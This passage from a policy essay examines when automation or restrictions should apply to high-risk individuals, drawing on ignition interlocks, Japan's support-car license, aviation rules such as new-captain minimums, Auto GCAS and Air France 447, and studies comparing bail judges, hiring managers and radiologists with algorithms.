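Interlocks clearly reduce repeat offenses while they are installed. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. While drivers had the device, their rate of rearrest for drunk driving was typically 67% lower than that of comparison groups, who mostly had suspended licenses. After the device was removed, the rates were similar.

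Many of those studies compared people who had chosen an interlock with people who had not, which is the problem Virginia now has. Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999) avoided this problem in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, a Maryland trial that randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders either to an interlock program or to the usual conditions for getting a license back. The interlock group's risk of another alcohol-related traffic violation was about 65% lower in the first year, but there was no clear difference once the restriction ended. The first-year reduction is close to the 67% from the review, which suggests that selection doesn't account for most of the effect.

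A second Maryland trial, reported by Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues in *Effects of Administrative Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (2011), had a more hopeful result. The restriction lasted two years instead of one. Violations were 36% lower during those two years and 26% lower in the two years afterward. The longer restriction may have given new habits time to form, though the two trials were years apart and differed in other ways.

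If the benefit ends when the device is removed, the length of the order matters a great deal. A device that prevents 67% of offenses for six months and none for the next two and a half years prevents only about 11% over the three years. Virginia's speeding orders last six months at most. In its template law, AAMVA recommends at least a year for a first enrollment, two for a second and three for a third.

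The pattern also suggests that an interlock mostly blocks dangerous trips rather than making dangerous drivers safe. A planner who gives control back on a fixed date, expecting selective automation to have reformed people, is relying on the least consistent part of the evidence.

### Japan's license for cars with assisted braking

Japan has a voluntary restricted license aimed more at older drivers than at offenders. Since May 2022, drivers have been able to exchange a normal license for one that is valid only for "support cars," which have automatic emergency braking and a system that limits sudden acceleration when the driver presses the wrong pedal. The equipment has to meet government standards, and devices fitted after purchase don't count. Anyone can apply, though the government designed the license for older people who are worried about their driving but not ready to stop. The license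 followed a public outcry over a 2019 crash in Tokyo, in which an 87-year-old driver killed a woman and her young daughter.

Very few people have applied for Japan's restricted license, which only lets them drive support cars, while more than 400,000 people there gave up their licenses altogether in 2022. Applicants gain little from the restricted license, since anyone can buy a support car and drive it on an ordinary license. Drivers who would accept the restriction probably already recognize the danger. With so few holders, researchers can't measure whether the restricted license prevents crashes.

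The same reform included a compulsory measure that does depend on a person's record. Drivers aged 75 and over who have committed certain violations in the previous three years must pass a driving test before they can renew. Those who fail lose the right to drive. If the government had offered them a support-car license instead, the measure would have been a true policy of automating by risk.

Universal rules may soon make the support-car license unnecessary. Japan began requiring automatic braking in new car models in November 2021 and plans to require protection against pedal mistakes in new models from September 2028. As older cars leave the road, the license will exclude fewer and fewer cars.

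### Putting the device in every car

Europe requires speed assistance in all new cars, but it rarely restrains drivers. Governments have so far been willing to impose stronger devices on only a few people.

In the US in 2024, 23% of speeding drivers in fatal crashes had a speeding conviction from the previous five years. As a rough estimate, if every such driver had a limiter that prevented 60% of their fatal crashes, the total number of fatal crashes involving speeding drivers would fall by about 14%. A warning in every car would do as well if it prevented 14% of all speeding drivers' fatal crashes. That is a modest target, but drivers can switch the warning off, and those who most enjoy speeding have the most reason to do so.

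A strong device in every car would do far more than either. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, predicted that limiters that no British driver could override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. They based these figures on the relationship between speed and crashes, not on observed results. The European Commission expects its full package of new vehicle safety rules, which includes speed assistance, to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. Most cars on European roads are still too old to have the equipment, so the effect on deaths will take years to appear.

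The European Union could move to satellite-controlled speed limits as early as 2030, according to *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026). In the United States, even a speed warning has been controversial. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required one in new cars.

For drunk driving, however, Congress has chosen to cover all new cars rather than only offenders' cars. The 2021 infrastructure law told NHTSA to require technology that detects an impaired driver without the driver having to do anything, then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for comments on possible designs in January 2024 but missed that November's deadline for a final rule. Carmakers will have two to three years to comply once NHTSA issues the rule.

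Putting alcohol detection systems in every car could save far more lives than interlocks for offenders could. Farmer (2021), in *Potential Lives Saved by In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Systems*, estimated that keeping everyone over the legal limit from driving would save more than 9,000 lives a year in the United States, about a quarter of all road deaths. That estimate assumes every car has a system that works perfectly, and replacing the existing cars would take well over a decade.

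Accuracy matters far more in a universal system, because almost everyone it tests is sober. Suppose drivers make 800 million trips a day and the system wrongly blocks one in 10,000. It would stop 80,000 sober trips a day, some of them to hospitals. The same error rate among 100,000 convicted drivers making four trips a day would stop 40. Interlocks avoid some of these errors by requiring the driver to breathe deeply into a sensor, which gives a clearer measurement than sampling the air in the cabin. Convicted drivers have to put up with this, but few lawmakers would require it of everyone else.

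## How does aviation match automation to pilots?

US airlines treat new captains as a higher risk than experienced ones. They limit the weather in which new captains may land but leave them in control of the airplane. eCFR's *Landing weather minimums* (1968), from the online edition of US federal regulations, covers captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of the type of airplane they are flying. In an instrument approach, pilots descend through cloud to a minimum height and must climb away if they can't see the runway by then. Each approach also has a minimum visibility. For a new captain, the minimum height rises by 100 feet and the minimum visibility by half a mile.

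At a typical well-equipped runway, the rule raises a new captain's minimums from 200 feet and half a mile to 300 feet and one mile. These are the lowest minimums it allows any new captain, so new captains can't fly Category II approaches, which can go down to 100 feet. If the weather is worse than the captain's minimums, the airplane has to wait or go to another airport. The rule reduces the harm expected from new captains by keeping them out of some of the hardest landings, but it isn't selective automation because no machine takes over.

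The trigger is a captain's experience, not their mistakes. A captain with 10,000 hours on one airliner starts counting again from zero on the next. However, captains with 100 hours in command of another type can replace up to 50 of the required hours with landings, at one landing per hour. FAA (1968) explained that captains on short routes gain the necessary experience sooner. First-time captains don't get this concession because they are learning the duties of command as well as the airplane.

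Hours are still a crude measure. If two captains qualify for the concession and make every landing themselves, one who flies one-hour trips meets the requirement after 50 landings, and one who flies ten-hour trips meets it after about ten. Several commenters on the FAA's 1967 proposal for this concession wanted to count instrument approaches instead, which would have measured the skill in question more directly. The FAA replied that this was outside the scope of the proposal.

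Another rule does transfer control, but from one pilot to the other. According to the Federal Register (1995), when the first officer has fewer than 100 hours in that type of aircraft, the captain must make all takeoffs and landings in certain situations. One of the two pilots must also have at least 75 hours in the type. The FAA adopted these rules after accidents and incidents that it blamed partly on inexperienced crews, including the 1987 crash of a Continental Airlines DC-9 on takeoff from Denver. An airline can guard against one pilot's inexperience without a machine because a second qualified pilot is on board, but most cars have nobody to fill that role.

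### Credit for automatic landing

Some airliners can land themselves in fog. In others, the pilot lands by hand using a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. If the airliner lands itself, a captain's inexperience at landing should matter less, which is an argument for relaxing the 100-hour rule.

The FAA once allowed something like this. *AC 120-28D* (1999), its guidance on landings in the worst visibility (Category III), let the FAA inspector responsible for an airline authorize credit for "High Limit Captains" under exemptions tied to Category III qualification. One exemption, recorded in the Federal Register (2001), covered members of the Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, and similar airlines. It let their captains use lower minimums during their first 100 hours through "an alternative means" that the FAA had approved.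 The notice doesn't mention automatic landing or head-up displays, but Category III training covers both, so they are indirectly connected to the credit. The credit seems to have depended on that training rather than on the equipment alone.

This is evidence only of past policy and doesn't establish what a new captain may do now. FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), the agency's record of the same guidance, lists its cancellation date as May 20, 2026. The training chapter of the newer guidance, FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), has no heading for such a credit. The newer guidance lets airlines consider a first officer's earlier low-visibility qualification when planning that pilot's captain training, but this doesn't waive the 100-hour rule.

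Under the 1999 guidance, pilots also needed less practice with the more automated system. A captain trained only in a simulator generally had to make ten landings with a head-up display in ordinary service before using it in Category III conditions. For automatic landing, one was enough, and a sufficiently advanced simulator could replace that one. Pilots had to refresh their use of the head-up display every 90 days but could go a year without using automatic landing. Pilots using either system still had to practice climbing away from a failed approach.

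In some weather, every pilot must use automation. The FAA's *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports* (2025) contains a template for airline authorizations that requires either automatic landing or a head-up display used to touchdown on a Category II approach with only 1,000 feet of visibility along the runway. This is a case trigger because it depends on the visibility, not the pilot's record.

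New captains are therefore kept out of the weather in which automation does the most. During an automatic landing, the captain still has to notice a fault and decide within seconds whether to continue, and a new captain has had the least practice at making that decision in that airplane. A planner who considered only landing skill might miss this and send new captains into that weather with automatic landing on.

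### Simplified controls for sport pilots

A 2025 US rule known as MOSAIC matches automation to lower skill. It lets sport pilots fly helicopters for the first time, but only those with "simplified flight controls." Sport pilots fly small aircraft for recreation and can carry only one passenger. They can qualify to fly airplanes with as little as 20 hours of flight time, compared with 40 for an ordinary private license.

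The pilot of a conventional helicopter must constantly make small corrections with both hands and both feet, and adjusting one control usually means adjusting the others. In an aircraft with simplified controls, the automation must be able to control the flight path and prevent loss of control in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*. The automation therefore does part of what the pilot would otherwise be trained to do, and the fact sheet lists "reduced flight hours" for certification as one benefit.

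Pilots at every level may fly these aircraft after training on the particular model. The automation is optional for experienced helicopter pilots, but sport pilots may fly only helicopters that have it. The requirement depends on the pilot's license, which reflects training rather than a prediction based on accidents.

A sport pilot can also have the restriction removed by showing skill. FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, a briefing for pilots, explains that someone who passes the practical test with simplified controls gets a license limited to that make and model. Passing another test in an aircraft of the same class with conventional controls removes the limit, though a sport pilot would first need a higher license to fly a conventional helicopter. Virginia's speed limiter comes off on a fixed date, whether or not the driver has improved. The aviation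 approach makes more sense where an examiner can test the missing skill. It would work less well for speeding, because almost any driver can keep to the limit during a test.

The FAA doesn't treat time in aircraft with simplified controls as equal to ordinary flight time. AOPA's *Details matter* warns that much of it won't count toward a private, commercial or airline license. Instructors with the standard certificate must also take their first instructor test with conventional controls before they can teach with simplified ones. Both rules make sense if pilots learn less about avoiding mistakes in an aircraft that prevents those mistakes.

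Nobody yet knows whether sport pilots will be safe in these helicopters. When the rule took full effect on July 24, 2026, sport pilots had the right to fly them, but manufacturers could not yet certify light-sport helicopters because the FAA had not accepted the necessary technical standard, according to Gleim Aviation's *The FAA MOSAIC Final Rule Is Fully in Effect* (2026).

Accident rates, once available, will need to be read alongside hours flown, because many of these pilots would not otherwise have flown a helicopter. If simplified controls halve the accident rate per hour but hours flown triple, total accidents rise by half. Pilots may reasonably accept the risk of these extra flights for themselves, but adding flights is different from making existing ones safer.

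### Recovering an aircraft from a dive

Fighter pilots are highly trained, but they can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented in cloud or concentrate so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with a stored terrain map. It does not measure whether the pilot is awake. When the predicted recovery would barely clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

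The timing matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that acted early would interrupt them and might endanger them, so they would switch it off. The engineers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it has very few false positives without needing to detect what is wrong with the pilot.

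In 2016, Aviation Week published a cockpit video of one save. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from about 17,000 feet with its engine at full power. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at around 8,700 feet, when the aircraft was flying at about 650 knots with its nose more than 50 degrees down. At that speed and angle, it was losing over 800 feet a second. The student regained consciousness during the recovery.

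By 2019 the system had seven confirmed saves, involving eight pilots, and there have been more since. These are strong evidence because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash without intervention. Counts of saves are usually weaker evidence, since people flagged as dangerous often do better the next time without any help.

### Landing for a pilot who cannot

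Auto GCAS needs control for only a few seconds, but an emergency landing system has to keep control until the aircraft stops. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland for a small airplane in 2020. It can start automatically or when a passenger presses a button. It accounts for the weather, runway length and remaining fuel when choosing an airport.

Autoland's trigger is harder to get right, as the Colorado flight with two conscious pilots showed. But the system can give a conscious pilot time to respond, and the pilot can easily switch it off. An unnecessary activation diverts the flight and disrupts other traffic, but that harm is far smaller than the benefit when a pilot has really collapsed. In that case, a passenger who can't fly would face almost certain death without Autoland, so even a mediocre automatic landing would be an improvement.

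Neither system requires anyone to decide in advance which pilots are weak, and a trigger based on pilots' records would have missed most of the people these systems are for. The systems don't help with errors that develop slowly or that the computer can't distinguish from normal flying, and an ordinary bad landing by an inexperienced pilot would not trigger either one.

### Protection for every pilot

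Airliners with electronic flight controls apply the same protections to all pilots, regardless of experience. In a modern Airbus, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the airplane from banking beyond 67 degrees, or from flying so slowly or with its nose so high that the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

Boeing's 777 has softer limits. Its controls become heavier as the airplane nears one, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. Europe's speed control for cars is a similar compromise.

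Uniform protection works well here because airline pilots almost never have a reason to bank by 70 degrees or stall the airplane. The cost of automating, *c*, is therefore close to zero once the system is installed. Good pilots can also benefit. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, its captain could pull the stick all the way back near the water without risking a stall. However, US accident investigators noted that the same software reduced the airplane's response to his final attempts to raise the nose.

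An airline would gain little by giving these protections only to its weaker pilots. It would have to identify those pilots correctly and keep two kinds of airplane, and its better pilots would lose a safeguard that rarely interferes with their flying.

### When the automation gives control back

The Airbus protections depend on sensors, so a sensor failure can disable them and the autopilot at the same time. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without stall protection.

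The captain was on a rest break, and the least experienced of the three pilots was flying. That pilot pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died when the airplane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

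The French investigators' 2012 final report found that neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed and manual flying at high altitude. The warnings were also confusing. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could then raise the speed reading enough to set the alarm off again. Better pilots might have saved the airplane, but the automation made their task harder.

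The handover worked like a state trigger in reverse, because the automation gave up control based on its own condition, whether or not the crew was ready. The crew had to understand the failure and fly by hand in conditions where they had hardly ever done so. This is a serious problem for selective automation. If weaker pilots get more automation and it can hand control back, they will fly by hand the least, and mostly in emergencies.

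Airbus and other airliners have become much safer overall as they have become more automated, but Flight 447 shows that a handover can still go very badly. One accident can't show how often this happens, or whether automation causes more deaths than it prevents.

### What pilots forget

Deskilling is the loss of ability through lack of practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested for it in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They graded 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read instruments and control the airplane by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognizing a failed instrument.

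Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these mental tasks. The experiment did not follow the same pilots over several years, so it can't prove that automation caused the difference. Pilots who are less attentive to begin with might daydream more and navigate worse.

In a companion experiment, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about as they flew the simulator. More automation gave the pilots more time to think, and the share of their thoughts about planning ahead and other broad aspects of the flight rose from 29% to 56%. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7% when something was going wrong.

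Hand-flying skills may fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Recent practice and training mattered more than total flying experience. This result fits poorly with the 747 simulator experiment, which found pilots' skills mostly intact, but Haslbeck and Hoermann tested many more pilots and measured how precisely they controlled the airplane. A pilot could still fly safely but less accurately than before.

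None of these experiments gave extra automation to weak pilots and compared them with similar pilots who didn't get it. They tested qualified airline pilots, so the effect on someone who never had the skill is uncertain. A sport pilot trained only on simplified controls has no conventional helicopter skills to lose, but depends entirely on the automation working.

Some invented figures show why the handover matters. Suppose a weak pilot would crash once in 100,000 flights without automation. With automation, the only danger is a failure that returns control to the pilot, which happens once in 10,000 flights. If the pilot mishandles one failure in 20, automation halves the risk to one crash in 200,000 flights. If lack of practice raises that to one failure in five, automation doubles the risk to one crash in 50,000 flights, even though it fails no more often.

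Pilots can keep practicing, or the automation can become good enough not to need them. Airlines have mostly chosen practice. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging them to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Garmin's Autoland takes the second approach and is designed for when nobody aboard can fly the plane.

### What other fields can copy

Airlines can maintain pilots' skills because they employ a limited number of pilots and test them often. An airline captain typically returns to a simulator every six to twelve months and can practice an engine failure there without endangering anyone. The United States has fewer than 200,000 people with an airline pilot's license and more than 200 million licensed drivers. Most drivers never take another driving test after their first, and hardly any have practiced taking over when automation fails.

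A car that hands control back to a weak driver in an emergency therefore copies the worst part of aviation automation without the training that makes it tolerable. It would be better for the car to stop safely on its own. If it can't do that, its automation should be limited to functions that keep the driver practicing, such as a speed cap.

The Auto GCAS approach needs much less of aviation's infrastructure. Automatic emergency braking in cars works on the same principle, acting when a collision is close, regardless of who is driving. But avoiding collisions is harder on the road, because pedestrians and other cars move, unlike mapped terrain, and a sudden stop can cause a crash behind. Braking late also leaves a car little room to avoid the collision, so it may only reduce the speed of the impact.

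The 100-hour rule would also be difficult to copy for drivers. An airline knows how many hours each captain has flown in each type of airplane, but a licensing agency doesn't know whether someone who has held a license for ten years has driven 200,000 miles or none. New-driver restrictions instead use age and time since licensing, which are easier to check but less accurate measures of driving experience.

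Airlines also have detailed recordings of how their pilots fly, including unstable approaches and hard landings that never led to an accident. In principle, airlines could use these to rank pilots far more accurately than crash records allow for drivers. US airlines mostly remove the pilots' names before analyzing the data, and use the results to fix procedures and training. Pilots' unions accept the recording largely on that condition. An airline that used the data to decide which pilots should hand control to a machine could lose the cooperation it needs to collect the data.

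## Which experts should lose discretion to an algorithm?

Courts record what bail judges decide and what released defendants do next, so researchers can compare judges with an algorithm without the judges' cooperation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. About 90% of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and about 10% made better ones. This suggests that only the judges who outperform the algorithm should keep their discretion.

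The algorithm is a simple point score, not AI. It adds points for facts such as a defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one predicting failure to appear in court and the other a new arrest. Judges see the scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and they can override it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

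### Comparing judges with the algorithm

A strict judge may have fewer released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again, even if the judge is bad at telling which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, they asked how much of this misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 90% with the lowest risk scores. Because both release the same share of defendants, any difference in misconduct comes from how they rank defendants, not from how strict the judge is.

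The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, but nobody can observe what they would have done if free. Released defendants with the same scores are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have noticed something worrying about the detained ones that isn't in the data.

The court's shift schedule offered a way around this. Judges worked in rotation, so people arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants but released different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues took all the defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so their misconduct rates were already close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers then fitted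 a line through all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released.

That estimate was 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating the calculation at other cutoffs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

The estimate depends on the shape of the line. A more flexible line lowered it from 14.7% to 13.5% for all defendants. But at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in a more cautious analysis, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes beyond that.

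### What the overrides achieved

At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had released people at random.

Releasing everyone would even have produced a lower misconduct rate (14.7%) than the judges' rate among the people they released (15.9%). But total misconduct would have been higher. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13.2 of every 100 defendants went on to miss court or face a new arrest, compared with 14.7 if all of them had been released.

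The shares of good and bad judges are quite uncertain. The 10% who beat the algorithm are about six people, and given the standard error, the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 14. The share who did no better than chance could be as low as 42%.

A judge pursuing some other goal might also look unskilled, but the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse in every group checked, including groups based on defendants' race and the seriousness of the charge. The same test would not work for sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence.

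The strong and weak judges used the facts in the risk score in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. Weak judges were more likely than strong ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. Weak judges also overreacted to bad news. After a hearing for someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weak judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while strong judges' rate barely changed.

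### How much is gained by sparing the best judges?

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a weaker group, whose misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and a stronger group, whose rate was 1.5 points below it. The average across all cases was 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate, so the weaker group must have handled about 78% of them.

| Who decides | Change in misconduct rate (percentage points) |
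|---|---|
| All judges, as now | 0 |
| The point score, in every case | −2.4 |
| The point score, replacing only the weaker group | −2.7 |
| A machine-learning model, in every case | −2.8 |
| A machine-learning model, replacing only the weaker group | −3.0 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from replacing the weaker judges. Letting the stronger ones keep deciding adds about 0.3 points, slightly less than the 0.4 points from switching from the point score to a better algorithm. Since the city already calculates the scores, the cost of automating, *c*, is mostly the value people place on having a judge decide. If that value is high, it may be a better reason to let the stronger judges keep deciding than the small reduction in misconduct.

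The table probably overstates how good the stronger judges were, because the researchers used the same cases to select and evaluate them. As with California's drivers, some of their results were luck. The definition of the stronger group was also lenient. It included every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, even one who was 80% likely to be worse.

The machine-learning model in the table follows a design that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. Their simulation for New York City suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Later research has given more support to selective automation than to replacing every judge. In a 2024 reanalysis of the same data, described in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), Ashesh Rambachan estimated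 that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to judges. The result of replacing all their decisions depended on how the policymaker weighed crime against detention.

### Finding the best judges

Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict whether a judge was in the stronger or weaker group, and neither did how often the judge overrode the algorithm. The one exception was a background in law enforcement, with former police officers 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

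Even that exception may be a coincidence. Angelova and colleagues tested eight characteristics, and if none of them mattered, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear statistically significant. A rule that took discretion away from former police officers would also take it from those who are good at the job.

A court therefore has to measure skill from outcomes, which requires many cases. The judges in the study averaged 611 cases each, and even with that many, chance alone can easily move a judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction. For a judge with 100 cases, the minimum for inclusion, the margin is about 8 points. Both margins exceed the 2.4-point average gap the court would be trying to detect.

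Suppose a judge really is 1.5 points better than the algorithm. To reduce the margin of error to 1.5 points, the court would need about 2,800 of that judge's cases, even if it knew the algorithm's misconduct rate exactly. At the average judge's pace, hearing that many would take more than 15 years. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performs.

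A judge's past results still help predict later ones. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who were predicted from their earlier cases to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the later cases. A court could use such predictions to improve its decisions overall, but it would often be wrong about particular judges.

The court would also have trouble correcting those mistakes, because judges who have to follow the algorithm no longer make the decisions that could show they have improved or were good all along. The court could let them decide a small random share of cases, but it would then take even longer to learn anything. It could also ask them to write down what they would have decided. That would be easy in this city, where judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, but people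 may take less care over a decision that has no effect.

Consistency is quicker to measure than accuracy, because it doesn't require waiting to see what defendants do. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same decision in similar cases about 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Whether a defendant is released therefore depends heavily on which magistrate is on duty, which is an argument for a common rule. But consistency is a poor test of who deserves discretion, because a magistrate who detained everyone without a telephone would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

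### A judge who did better than the algorithm

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favorable to algorithms. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge could require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, another simple score, which uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The algorithm alone would have produced more false positives than the judge, meaning people required to post bail who would not have been arrested again if released without bail.

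All the decisions came from a single judge, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, this judge may have been one who could.

The two studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, but the Wisconsin comparison included the algorithm's own threshold for requiring cash bail. In cases where the judge worked without the algorithm's recommendation, the judge required cash bail 25% of the time and the algorithm would have required it 36% of the time, according to counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Greiner told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to be set too harshly, and the researchers thought recalibrating it could solve the problem.

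An algorithm could rank defendants better than most judges and still make worse decisions if its cutoff is wrong. A court would have to check both the ranking and the cutoff before taking discretion away from any judge.

How well the algorithm did also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone without bail who is then arrested again. At lower ratios the researchers could not tell from the data which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio they tried.

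They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, but given only those facts, they would still have less information about the defendant than the judge does.

Those facts may matter little in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final report, which found that people with high scores for failing to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The report also estimated that bail decisions changed the behavior of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, neither a better judge nor a better algorithm could prevent much misconduct, although the decision still matters a lot to someone who can't afford bail.

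### Hiring managers, advisers and radiologists

Among hiring managers, unlike bail judges, frequent overrides seem to be a warning sign. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three groups, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose someone from the middle group over an available applicant from the top group hired people who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants.

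A firm could use this to decide which managers should lose discretion, and it would be much easier than estimating each manager's skill. But length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, and the result may not hold for skilled jobs, where an interview can reveal more.

Discretion is more valuable when experts can gather information that the algorithm lacks. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied generally took less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. College advisers have far more opportunity to learn about their students. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines the records of five advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged students at risk of failing and held 5,269 meetings with them. About two thirds of the advisers' interventions appeared to draw on information the software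 lacked, such as a student's money troubles or career plans. The statistical test can't prove that the advisers used this information well. Still, in a randomized trial, students in the program were more likely to graduate than those with ordinary advising.

Doctors also differ in skill. In 2022 the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu published a study of radiologists who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They should have missed fewer if all the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in caution. The economists estimated that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

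They also found a reason not to impose the same cutoff on everyone. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so a radiologist who has trouble telling whether a patient has it is right to diagnose it more readily. If that radiologist were allowed to diagnose pneumonia only as often as a skilled colleague does, they would miss more cases. A rule that restricts weak experts without improving their judgment can therefore do harm, even if it makes their decisions look more like those of the best experts.

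### Helping weaker experts instead of replacing them

There is less reason to replace weak experts if AI can bring them close to the level of strong ones. The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers who had used the assistant also remained more productive during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it. In aviation, the worry is that automation instead erodes skills.

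The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old. A better model could help weak workers even more, but it could also make replacing them more attractive. Suppose a weak radiologist misreads 10% of scans and a program misreads 6%. Helping the radiologist is better than replacement only if it brings their error rate below 6%. If the program improves to 3%, the radiologist's error rate with its help has to be below 3%.

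Radiologists do not seem to benefit from AI as predictably as customer-support workers. In 2024 Feiyang Yu and colleagues reported on 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI help. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and the weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than the stronger ones. Wrong predictions from the AI made the radiologists less accurate. A hospital would therefore have to test each doctor with and without the tool, on scans where the right answer is known, rather than assume that the tool will help junior doctors catch up. This is much easier than measuring a bail judge's skill, because many doctors can read the same scan and every answer can be checked.

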